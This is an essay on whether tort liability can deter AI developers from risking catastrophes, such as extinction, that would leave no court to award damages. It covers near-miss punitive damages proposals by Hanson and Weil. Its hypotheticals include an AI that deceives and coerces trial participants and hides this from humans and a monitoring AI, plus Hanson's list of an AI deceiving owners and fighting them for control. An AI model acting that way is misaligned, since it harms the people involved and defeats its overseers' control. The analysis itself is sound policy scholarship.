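# Liability law and catastrophes that would leave no court to impose it

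## How the threat of damages is meant to make companies careful

Liability law makes people and companies pay for harm they cause to others. Lawyers and economists value it partly because it compensates victims and partly because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Both benefits depend on courts that can hear a claim and collect the money. Some disasters would leave no such courts, and human extinction is the extreme case. The question of whether the threat of damages can help prevent disasters of that size now mainly concerns developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers fear that their systems could cause one.

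### Torts, damages and rules

The relevant law is tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. Most tort law in the United States is state law. Judges developed its principles case by case, though legislatures now amend them by statute. Britain, Canada and other common-law countries have broadly similar rules.

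Most torts that matter here are cases of negligence, in which a defendant is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The person suing must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. To prove causation, they must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A motorist who hits a pedestrian because he was looking at a phone is negligent, but he would owe nothing if he had been driving with reasonable care, however bad the injury.

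Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability only to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities and, in a weaker form that varies by state, to sellers of defective products.

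AI developers are mostly subject to negligence rather than strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts are also slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. The first suits concern harm to individuals. Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they attribute to its chatbot, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases about harm to teenagers. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a larger, hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which then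 escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company might well be liable for careless containment.

A defendant who loses usually pays compensatory damages, which compensate the victim for the harm suffered. If carelessness destroyed $3,000 worth of property, the award is $3,000. Victims can also recover for pain and suffering, which juries have to estimate. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, Weil explains that US courts allow them only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the compensatory award.

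Liability for damages is ex post, meaning that a court imposes the duty to pay after harm has happened. Ex ante rules, such as permit requirements, safety duties and bans, apply before any harm. A regulator's fine for breaking one of these rules is part of ex ante regulation, because the company owes it whether or not anybody was hurt. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can also take effect before harm, but a private party has to ask a judge for it.

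### The model of the careful company

The economic case for liability is that a company takes a precaution when it costs less than the payments the company can expect to avoid. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives the standard version. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. More care makes an accident less likely, but each additional dollar reduces the probability by less. The best level of care, x*, minimizes the total cost to society, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h. At that level, one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar.

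Suppose a chemical plant has a 5% chance each year of a leak that would do $10 million of harm to its neighbours. A safety valve costing $200,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. This would reduce expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000 a year, so the valve is worth having. A containment wall costing another $150,000 a year would remove the remaining 1%, but society does better without it because it would prevent only $100,000 a year in expected harm.

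Under strict liability the owner faces the same sum, because it must pay a dollar in damages for every dollar of harm. The owner therefore buys the valve and leaves out the wall. Economists say that the owner internalises the risk, meaning that the losses the plant may impose on others become part of the owner's expected costs.

Negligence leads to the same level of care in a different way. Suppose the court considers installing the valve reasonable care. An owner who installs it spends $200,000 and owes nothing if a leak happens anyway, while an owner who doesn't faces expected damages of $500,000. Shavell credits the economist John Brown with the proof, published in 1973, that both rules lead to optimal care.

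Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, while under negligence it must also work out what the right precautions were and whether the defendant took them, which is hard when the technology is new. The two rules can also lead to different decisions about whether to engage in the activity at all. Suppose the plant earns $50,000 a year after paying for the valve, but the remaining leaks cost the neighbours an average of $100,000 a year, so the plant does more harm than good. The owner would close it under strict liability, but under negligence a careful owner pays for none of those leaks and keeps it running. This difference matters a lot for a technology that stays dangerous after every reasonable precaution, because the most important decision may be whether to build it.

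One appeal of liability is that officials don't need to know in advance which precautions work. This is Weil's main argument for applying it to AI, since the companies hold most of the expertise and the law should give them a reason to find out what safety requires. Shavell cites estimates that litigation costs a dollar or more in administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. But those costs arise only when somebody has been harmed, whereas inspectors and licensing offices cost money every year.

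A company chooses its precautions based on the damages it expects to pay, so juries don't have to be precise. Errors in both directions leave that expectation roughly unchanged, but a ceiling on damages lowers it by cutting the largest awards without raising any others. Shavell shows that companies then take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity.

### Assets too small to pay

A company's own wealth sets a ceiling on the damages it can be made to pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists inability to pay as one of four considerations in choosing between liability and safety regulation, along with the chance of escaping suit, who knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) treats inability to pay more fully. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof". Someone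 with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because either way they lose everything. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may spend too little on making it safe.

When the company's assets y are smaller than the harm h, the model uses y in place of h. If the owner of the chemical plant has only $2 million, the valve saves the owner 4% of that under strict liability, or $80,000, so the owner will not pay $200,000 for it. The leak is as likely and as harmful as before, but the owner bears less of the loss.

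Negligence preserves the incentive to take care somewhat better than strict liability does. An owner with $4.5 million would skip the valve under strict liability, where it reduces expected payments by $180,000. Under negligence the same owner would buy it, because taking due care removes the entire expected payment of $225,000. Ramakrishnan applies the point to an AI developer with assets of less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability it has no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would take all it has. Under negligence it might persuade a jury that it had been careful by choosing the safer release. But the incentive also weakens under negligence when assets are far enough below the harm. The owner with $2 million would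 skip the valve under either rule.

Insurance fills only part of the gap. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims, so many such people will buy little cover or none. Legislators can make insurance compulsory, which works well when insurers can observe a company's precautions and set premiums accordingly. When they can't, a fully insured company has even less reason to be careful than one that stands to lose its own assets. The amount of cover available is also limited. Weil put the largest liability policies at around $10 billion.

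### The chance of escaping suit

A wrongdoer may also never be held liable for the harm. Victims may not know who hurt them, or may find a lawsuit too expensive. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a person who never learns that a thief used an AI system to help steal their bank login. If courts hold the wrongdoer liable only with probability q, its expected payment is q times the harm, and it will take too little care.

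The standard way to correct for the chance of escaping liability is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer is held liable. Suppose a company dumps toxic waste at night, causing $1 million of harm, and has a one in four chance of being held liable. If it is held liable, it should pay $4 million, which makes its expected payment $1 million, equal to the harm. The extra $3 million is punitive damages in the sense used here, and its purpose is deterrence. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that deterrence ordinarily justifies such damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Where escape is unlikely, compensation is already enough, and anything more pushes companies to take wasteful precautions or give up useful business. The paper makes an exception for malicious acts, where the extra payment takes away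 a gain that should not count as a benefit to society. American courts do not follow this formula closely and give more weight to how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is.

The multiplier works only if someone can estimate q, the probability that the company is held liable, and the company can pay the larger sum. It therefore fails when a company often escapes liability and has few assets. The formula also requires q to be above zero. Weil tries to avoid that condition by proposing punitive damages for catastrophes that companies merely risked.

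### Harm that a company can pay for, and harm that it cannot

To analyze deterrence, it helps to sort harms by what would happen to a claim for damages afterwards. Payable harm is small enough for the responsible company and its insurers to pay for in full. Bankrupting harm is more than the company can pay for, but the courts still work. Court-ending harm, which includes extinction, leaves no court able to hear the case or enforce a judgment.

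How much harm a company can pay for depends on its wealth. A loss of $50 billion might ruin a start-up but leave a technology giant solvent. The point at which harm would end the courts depends on how much damage the legal system can survive, not on the defendant's wealth. Weil groups bankrupting and court-ending harm together as "practically non-compensable", which makes sense for a lawyer asking whether victims will get their money. But the two are quite different for the company, which still loses everything it owns if the harm bankrupts it and the courts survive. A million deaths, at $10 million each, would come to $10 trillion, more than any company could pay, yet the courts in a large country might well keep working.

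To illustrate the difference with numbers, suppose a developer worth $1 trillion releases an AI system that might cause any one of three disasters. For simplicity, liability is strict, the developer has no insurance, and victims always sue and win wherever a court exists.

| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Expected social loss | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payable harm | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
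| Bankrupting harm | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Court-ending harm (extinction) | 0.1% | $80 quadrillion | $80 trillion | nothing |

In the first row, the developer bears the whole expected loss, as the model intends. In the second, it can lose at most its $1 trillion, so it counts only a fifth of the harm. A $2 billion precaution that eliminated the bankrupting risk would save society $5 billion in expected losses but save the developer only $1 billion, so the developer would lose money by taking it. In the third row, nobody would be left to pay damages or to order payment.

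The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. The value placed on extinction, $80 quadrillion, is open to dispute. It is 8 billion lives multiplied by $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use for one life when they weigh safety rules. Courts tend to award less, since damages for a death usually leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. The agencies' figure is also meant for small risks, so applying it to the death of everyone is a large step, and the total is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Some philosophers would call the total far too low because it gives no weight to future generations, and others doubt that any sum of money can express such a loss. The example does not depend on the exact figure. At a thousandth of $80 quadrillion, the expected loss from extinction would still be $80 billion, sixteen times the expected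 loss from the bankrupting harm, and the developer's expected liability for it would still be zero.

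## The argument that liability stops where the courts stop

In the example, the developer expects to pay nothing for causing human extinction, however large the loss. Skeptics of liability conclude from cases like this that the threat of damages cannot discourage a company from risking a disaster that would leave no court to award them.

1. The threat of damages makes a company more careful only to the extent that the company expects to pay them.
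2. A company pays damages only if a court can hear the claim and enforce a judgment.
3. Some disasters, including human extinction, would leave no court able to do so.
4. Therefore, the threat of damages for those disasters does not make companies more careful about causing them.

The first premise comes from the economic model of the careful company. The premise about courts also covers settlements, which is how most tort claims end, because a defendant settles to avoid a judgment and has no reason to settle if no court could give one. Courts would also have to keep working long after the disaster, because a final judgment often comes years or even decades after the victim files the claim, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. The premise that some disasters would leave no court is hard to dispute for extinction. For anything less, it depends on how much destruction a legal system can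 survive.

The conclusion covers only damages for the catastrophe itself. A skeptic who claims that liability does nothing to reduce the risk of extinction needs the further premise that the prospect of paying for smaller harms would not lead companies to take precautions that also make extinction less likely. Defenders of liability, including Weil, dispute that premise but accept the rest of the argument.

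### Who has made the argument

Legal scholars were complaining about the law's weakness against catastrophes well before AI became the main worry. In 2004 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a book about disasters that could end civilisation or kill everyone. It concentrates on asteroid strikes, particle-accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Posner also considered superintelligent machines but set them aside because they would need decades of further scientific advance (Parson 2007, *The Big One*).

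In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner wrote that the law "is making little contribution to the control of catastrophic risks". One reason he gave is that too few lawyers and judges are comfortable with scientific questions. Better training might fix that, but there would still be no court after an extinction. Posner's complaint therefore supports the skeptics' general pessimism about the law more than their argument that liability stops where the courts stop.

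The law professor Jonathan Wiener came closer to this argument. In a review of Posner's book (Wiener 2005, *Book Reviews*), he contrasted its subject with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people deplete a shared resource such as a fishery. A shrinking resource gives some warning through shortages and rising prices, and institutions often respond in time. Posner's disasters might come suddenly and without warning, and Wiener suggested calling them a "tragedy of the uncommons". In a later lecture, summarised in CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, he listed "underdeterrence" among the reasons societies neglect such risks. The word ordinarily means that the expected penalty for dangerous conduct is too small to discourage it, and a penalty of zero is the extreme case.

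Wiener also argued that the best reason for taking precautions early is that nobody can learn from experience of these disasters. This is a particular problem for tort law, because judges work out what reasonable care requires one case at a time, and if an industry's first accident is one of these disasters, there will be no later cases in which to do so.

Writers on AI who doubt that liability is enough have mostly based their case on insolvency. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms that exceed its capitalization. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because enormous awards seem unfair to them, so a company may expect to pay less than it could afford. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law for advanced AI if they had to pick one.

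Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion about harms that would bankrupt a developer. In a 2024 newspaper article, he had argued for building on tort law. He thought detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing and that penalties after the fact could no longer be the main strategy.

The plainest statements that a catastrophe could leave no one to sue, or no working court, come from people who want more liability. "There is no one to bring a lawsuit over human extinction," Weil wrote in a Noema magazine essay calling for strict liability. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, distinguishes an award that would bankrupt the company from a harm so disruptive that the legal system no longer functions, and treats the second as worse. It then recommends punitive damages in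 smaller cases. Weil also concedes that liability probably won't deter enough if the disasters people fear most are unlikely to be preceded by near misses, meaning incidents that did little or no harm but could have become catastrophes. Both sides agree that nobody can sue over extinction, but they disagree about what liability can do before then.

### Why larger damages don't help

Multiplying damages by 1/q makes up for a company's chance of escaping liability only if q, the probability that a court holds it liable, is above zero. When q is zero, 1/q is undefined, and a company facing an award of D expects to pay 0 × D, which is zero however large D is. A legislature could set the damages for human extinction at a trillion dollars or a trillion trillion, and the company would still expect to pay nothing.

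A few people and some sort of court could survive almost any disaster short of extinction, so q might not be exactly zero, but a very small q isn't much better. A company cannot pay more than its assets y, so the multiplier works fully only if the increased award, h/q, is no larger than y, which means q must be at least h/y. For the developer worth $1 trillion, a harm of $10 billion meets this condition if the chance of liability is at least 1%. A harm of $5 trillion can never meet it, because q would have to be at least 5 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

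Suppose a disaster would kill nearly everyone, with a 1% chance of leaving a court that could take all of the developer's $1 trillion. If the disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening, the developer's expected liability would be 0.1% × 1% × $1 trillion, or $10 million. The expected loss to everyone would be close to $80 trillion.

The multiplier normally works because damages in the cases that reach court can also cover the cases that don't. If a company dumps toxic waste on many nights and is caught once, the court can charge it for the other nights too. This fails for extinction because no case of that kind could ever reach court. Weil's proposal still moves the charge to a case that a court can hear, but uses cases of smaller harm.

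### Remedies for insolvency

Several reforms can make it more expensive to cause harm large enough to bankrupt whoever is responsible. They work by giving a court more money to collect or more people to hold liable, so they are no use if there is no court.

One of these reforms is joint liability. As Weil explained on AXRP, most US states let a victim collect the whole judgment from any one of the parties responsible for the same injury, and that party can then claim contributions from the others. Suppose the developer in the example shares responsibility with a cloud-computing company worth $3 trillion. After a $5 trillion disaster, victims could now collect $4 trillion. The developer still can't lose more than its own $1 trillion, but its partner has an expected liability of $3 billion, which gives it a good reason to insist on precautions. When a reader suggested joint liability as an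 answer to AI risk, Weil replied that it does little good if "no one is alive to sue or be sued".

Larger reserves have the same limit. If legislators required the developer to hold another $1 trillion, its expected liability for the bankrupting harm would double from $1 billion to $2 billion, but its expected liability for extinction would remain zero. The extra reserve would not give shareholders more to lose from extinction either, because they would lose that money wherever they kept it.

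Compulsory insurance has a similar problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that requiring a company to insure against damages larger than it could pay itself might improve its incentives, although insurers usually insist on a cap. But an insurer bases its premiums on the claims it expects to pay, and nobody will make a claim after extinction. The insurer therefore has no reason to charge a developer more for making extinction more likely, unless the same conduct also makes smaller claims more likely.

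When a company goes bankrupt, its managers ordinarily keep their own savings. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could put those savings at risk by making officers and directors personally liable if their company wrongfully causes a catastrophe after failing to hire independent investigators or auditors. A director with $100 million and a 0.1% chance of losing it would have an expected loss of $100,000. This is tiny compared with the harm, but it might be enough to get the auditors hired. If the catastrophe also ended the courts, however, the director would lose nothing under the rule.

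The choice between negligence and strict liability stops mattering as well. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among the safety programmes below. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss, first for society and then for the developer under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer |
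|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. A negligence rule can improve on this, as it did for the chemical plant. If the court regards the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing after an accident, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic programme.

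The improvement comes entirely from the prospect of winning in court. If the same accident would cause extinction, the developer loses its $5 billion whether or not it was careful, so it chooses the basic programme under either rule. Ramakrishnan observes that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practice offers some protection from insolvency. They could not say this about a disaster that nobody will litigate.

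### Prison, fines and bad publicity

The argument applies to any penalty imposed only after the harm. A long prison sentence for causing a catastrophe might frighten an executive who has little to fear from the company's bankruptcy, but it requires a prosecutor, a judge and a prison, just as a fine requires a government that can collect it.

Ramakrishnan cites evidence that the bad publicity from litigation often deters companies more than the money does, so an estimate of liability based only on damages may understate how well lawsuits discourage ordinary accidents. Extinction would leave no public to think less of a company, so bad publicity adds no similar deterrent in that case.

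The argument depends on when a penalty is imposed, whether it is civil or criminal. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required safety test while everyone is still alive, and a prosecutor can charge someone with recklessly endangering others before anybody is hurt. People who feared that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth likewise sought an injunction to prevent the harm, but a court dismissed their suit for lack of jurisdiction (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*).

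### Self-preservation as a substitute for law

Even without the law, a company has a reason to avoid extinction, because it would not survive either. On AXRP, Weil granted that destroying the world is bad for whoever does it, but added that people don't feel this as strongly as they would feel the loss of eight billion lives and all future civilisation.

In the running example, extinction would cost the developer its entire $1 trillion. At a probability of 0.1%, this is an expected loss of $1 billion, the same as from a bankrupting judgment with the same probability. The table compares the developer's position with and without liability law, assuming that only a court can make it pay for a disaster that people survive.

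| Outcome | Expected loss to society | Developer's expected loss without liability law | Developer's expected loss with it | Difference the law makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payable harm | $100 million | nothing | $100 million | $100 million |
| Bankrupting harm | $5 billion | nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Extinction | $80 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |

So the developer does have some incentive to prevent extinction, but it does not come from liability law and is far too small. A measure that halved only the risk of extinction would be worth up to $500 million to the developer and $40 trillion to everyone. A measure that halved only the risk of the bankrupting harm would also be worth $500 million to the developer, but $2.5 billion to everyone. If the two cost the same and the developer could afford only one, it would have no financial reason to choose the one that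 reduces the risk of extinction.

This result does not depend on a high value for human life. According to Wiener, Posner assumed just $50,000 a life, when the US government was using about $7 million. Posner counted the six billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, six billion more in the future. He put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion and called this a minimum. Parson criticises Posner's cost-benefit framework as thin and unevenly applied, and the exact figure is unreliable. But even at $600 trillion, halving the risk would be worth $300 billion to everyone combined, 600 times what it is worth to the developer.

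Self-preservation should still be enough to make a developer take cheap precautions. If $200 million of security work would halve the risk of extinction, the developer should pay for it without a legal incentive. The problem is expensive precautions, and delay may be the most expensive of all. On AXRP, Weil gives the example of a system with a one in a million chance of causing extinction. He wants the developer to delay its release for six months if better safety tools might arrive by then. If a company worth $1 trillion releases the system immediately, the expected loss is $1 million to the company and $80 billion to everyone. A business with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour.

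The decision to release a system at all shows the same gap. If a release would bring in $50 billion of profit, the developer could accept a risk of extinction of nearly 5% before the release lost it money on average. If the loss to society from extinction is $80 quadrillion, the same profit would justify a risk of only about one in 1.6 million. Benefits to other people would raise the risk society could accept, perhaps by a lot, but they would have to be enormous to bring it near 5%.

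The $1 trillion understates what the people involved would lose, since they would also lose their other investments and their lives. At $10 million a life, a 0.1% chance of death is an expected loss of $10,000 per person. For a company with 10,000 employees, this adds $100 million to the expected private loss of $1 billion. Many of the people involved presumably also care about their families and about strangers. Ramakrishnan warns against modelling AI companies as purely self-interested, but thinks it equally unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

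Self-preservation also depends on what the company believes about the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to release AI systems are those that judge their own systems safest, rightly or wrongly. They raise this as a problem for liability, which also works through a company's expectations. But a company that underestimates the risk of ordinary accidents will start losing lawsuits, and its insurers and competitors will notice. Nothing similar corrects an underestimate of the risk of extinction.

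Competition between developers also makes self-preservation a weak substitute for liability law. A court charges a company for harm it caused itself, so a company that holds back keeps its money if a rival's system does the damage. In an extinction, both lose everything. A developer that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system within months may therefore decide, perhaps correctly, that its own restraint would hardly improve its chances of survival.

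### Catastrophes that the people responsible survive

A catastrophe could end the courts without killing everyone, and the people who caused it might survive. Suppose that releasing an AI system has a 0.1% chance of killing a billion people and bringing down every working legal system. At $10 million a life, the expected loss from the deaths alone is $10 trillion. The developer's expected liability for this outcome is zero, as it is for extinction, but here self-preservation may not give the developer a reason to prevent it either.

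The company would probably not survive in its present form. Its shares, patents and bank balances have value largely because courts enforce property rights and contracts. But the people who ran it might still have shelter, computers and control of powerful AI systems. If these were worth as much to them as what they had lost, the expected private loss of $1 billion would disappear.

The developer's leaders might even gain from the collapse. If they valued their new power at $500 billion more than everything they had lost, a 0.1% chance of collapse would add $500 million to their expected benefit from releasing the system.

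People who set out to seize power with AI intend to put themselves beyond the reach of the courts, and they would face one only if they failed. The prospect of life in prison may well discourage a plot with a 90% chance of failure, but it deters less as the chance of success rises, and it does not deter plotters who are certain to win. The nearest equivalent to a failed plot among accidents is a near miss, after which a court can still hear a case.

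## The reply that courts can charge for catastrophe in smaller cases

After a near miss, a court could make the company pay for the harm it did and add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. Supporters of these near-miss damages argue that a company that risks causing extinction may be even more likely to cause a smaller accident, and can expect to pay for both risks if that accident reaches court.

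### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed charging for smaller cases in a blog post, *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario where an AI system finds a way to improve itself very quickly, acquires aims its owners never intended, hides this from them and eventually kills everyone. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, but he thought that a scenario with so many parts would probably produce many near misses for every complete version. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or break free of its owners without being able to do much damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would also work hard to avoid the worst case.

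Hanson wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and cost little if it is low, so his formula doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk. Liability is strict, and the company owes

D = (M + H) × F^k

where H is the harm to the victims and k is the number of conditions, from a list of eight, that contributed to it. Lawmakers choose M, which must be above zero, and F, which must be above one. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had an owner who monitored it negligently, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

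Suppose lawmakers set M at $1 million and F at 10. A company whose system does $10 million of harm would owe $1.1 billion if two of the conditions contributed and $11 billion if three did. With three conditions, the company would owe $1 billion even if the harm were close to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to predict that AI will kill everyone, said that if governments enforced the scheme worldwide he "could see it actually helping".

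On AXRP, Weil called the formula fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition the same weight. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so juries could still easily disagree about how many were met. With F at 10, one disputed condition changes the award tenfold. Weil would rather base damages directly on the risk the company took, though this requires estimating that risk, which Hanson was trying to avoid.

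### Weil's clinical trial

Weil set out his own version at length in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ramakrishnan cites the latest draft as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Weil presented the framework at Harvard in February 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover uninsurable catastrophic risks.

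Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the fullest worked example. A company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and they sue.

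The company presumably thought the system was safe, or it would not have used it. But it could not have been confident that a system willing to deceive people would first do so in a drug trial, where the damage was limited. If the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil would add that sum to the $10 million of compensation, so each participant would win $20 million on top of the $100,000.

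The $2 billion covers only disasters too large for the company and its insurers to pay for, since ordinary compensation already deals with the rest. On AXRP, Weil suggested that courts start with a low threshold, near the $10 billion he thinks insurers now cover, and let companies argue for a higher one. A company that proved it could buy a $100 billion policy would owe near-miss damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion.

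The participants need not keep all the money, because $20 million is 200 times what each of them lost, and the company's incentive depends on what it pays, whoever receives it. Weil's paper discusses diverting part of the award to a fund for AI safety. In 2024, Hanson added a note to his post saying that part of the damages should go to a much more diffuse recipient than the victims.

### When the near miss might not happen

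An award of $2 billion covers the whole risk only if the company was certain to cause an incident like the one in the clinical trial. If the incident had only a 10% chance of happening, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk that cost everyone else $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference.

| Chance of the incident | Expected payment if the award is $2 billion | Award needed to charge for the whole risk | Needed award per victim |
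|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $200 billion | $2 billion |

This is the familiar multiplier for the chance of escaping liability, except that it uses the probability, s, that the company causes a near miss and a court hears about it. If the expected harm from uncompensable disasters is N, the award has to be N/s.

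Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages in a companion post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- N is the total expected harm, from the company's conduct, of the kind that nobody could compensate. In the clinical trial it is $2 billion.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, here $100,000.
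- CT is the total compensable harm that the company's conduct was expected to cause.
- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this elasticity over all the compensable harms.

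Suppose for now that all the injuries have the same elasticity, so that EP/EA is 1. If the incident was certain, CT is $10 million. Each participant suffered 1% of that harm, so each receives 1% of N, or $20 million. If the incident had a 10% chance, CT is only $1 million, because that was the harm expected beforehand. Each participant's $100,000 is now a tenth of CT, so each receives $200 million and the company pays $20 billion in all, as shown in the table. This method works because the company's total expected compensation equals CT, so its total expected punitive damages equal N.

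Weil's advice on measuring CT undoes this correction. He assumes that the company will withdraw the system once it misbehaves, so a jury can add up the harm the system has done. That makes CT $10 million however unlikely the incident was, and the award goes back to $2 billion. To charge for the whole risk, the jury would have to estimate how likely the incident was, which is much harder than adding up losses. It would also have to accept the odd-looking result that a company pays more for an accident because it was rare.

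The elasticities assign more of the punitive damages to injuries that reveal something about the danger. Suppose the same system also overcharges patients by a total of $10 million through billing errors. Fixing the errors would do little to stop the system from deceiving people. Suppose also that both harms were certain, and that EP is 0.9 for the trial participants and 0.1 for the overcharged patients, for an average of 0.5. Each of the hundred participants then receives $18 million, or $1.8 billion in total, while the overcharged patients share $200 million. Fixing the deception would therefore save the company most of the punitive damages, far more than fixing the billing errors would.

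Weil also wants to stop companies from profiting by preventing small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If a company reduces the chance of the clinical-trial incident from 10% to 5% but leaves the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, CT halves and the award doubles to $40 billion, so the company's expected punitive damages stay at $2 billion. The company could avoid these damages only by eliminating near misses altogether, and Weil admits that the scheme could fail in this way.

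### What the company can pay

A company's wealth limits the near-miss damages it can pay, just as it limits compensation. In the running example, the developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. Suppose this accident would be a near miss for both of the larger disasters. After compensating the victims, the developer would have $990 billion left, so its expected near-miss damages are at most 1% of that, or $9.9 billion.

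That is enough to deal with the bankrupting harm, which has an expected cost to society of $5 billion but exposes the developer to only $1 billion in expected liability. An award of $400 billion after the near miss would add the missing $4 billion in expected liability, and the developer could pay it. Near-miss damages could therefore solve the insolvency problem in this example, if a court could impose an award 40 times the compensation.

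The expected loss from extinction is $80 trillion. A court would have to award $8,000 trillion after the near miss to charge for all of it. The developer's largest expected payment, $9.9 billion, is about one eight-thousandth of the expected loss.

More generally, if the developer has assets y and pays compensation c, its expected near-miss damages cannot exceed s(y − c). If s is 1%, the developer can pay in full only for a risk of extinction of up to about one in 8 million. If the near miss were certain, this would rise to about one in 81,000. Weil's post uses the example of a one in a million risk of extinction, which has an expected cost of $80 billion on the figures used here. The developer could pay for that risk in full only if a near miss had at least an 8% chance of happening and reaching court.

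On AXRP, Weil conceded that if a near miss had carried a 50% chance of existential catastrophe, the award would be too large to collect. He contrasted this with risks of one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in a million. But if extinction costs $80 quadrillion, even the award for a one in 1,000 risk would be far more than any company could pay. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay.

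A partial charge could still change the developer's behaviour a lot. Without near-miss damages, halving the chance of the $10 billion accident saves the developer $50 million in expected liability. If near-miss damages meant the accident would cost the developer everything it has, the same reduction would save it $5 billion, so it would spend up to a hundred times as much on preventing the accident.

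The developer would have no similar reason to reduce the risk of extinction itself. If it cut that risk from 0.1% to 0.01% without making the near miss less likely, the correct award would fall from $8,000 trillion to $800 trillion, but the developer would lose $1 trillion either way. For risks this large, near-miss damages encourage developers only to prevent near misses, and they reduce the risk of extinction only if the same precautions happen to prevent both.

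### The need for malice or recklessness

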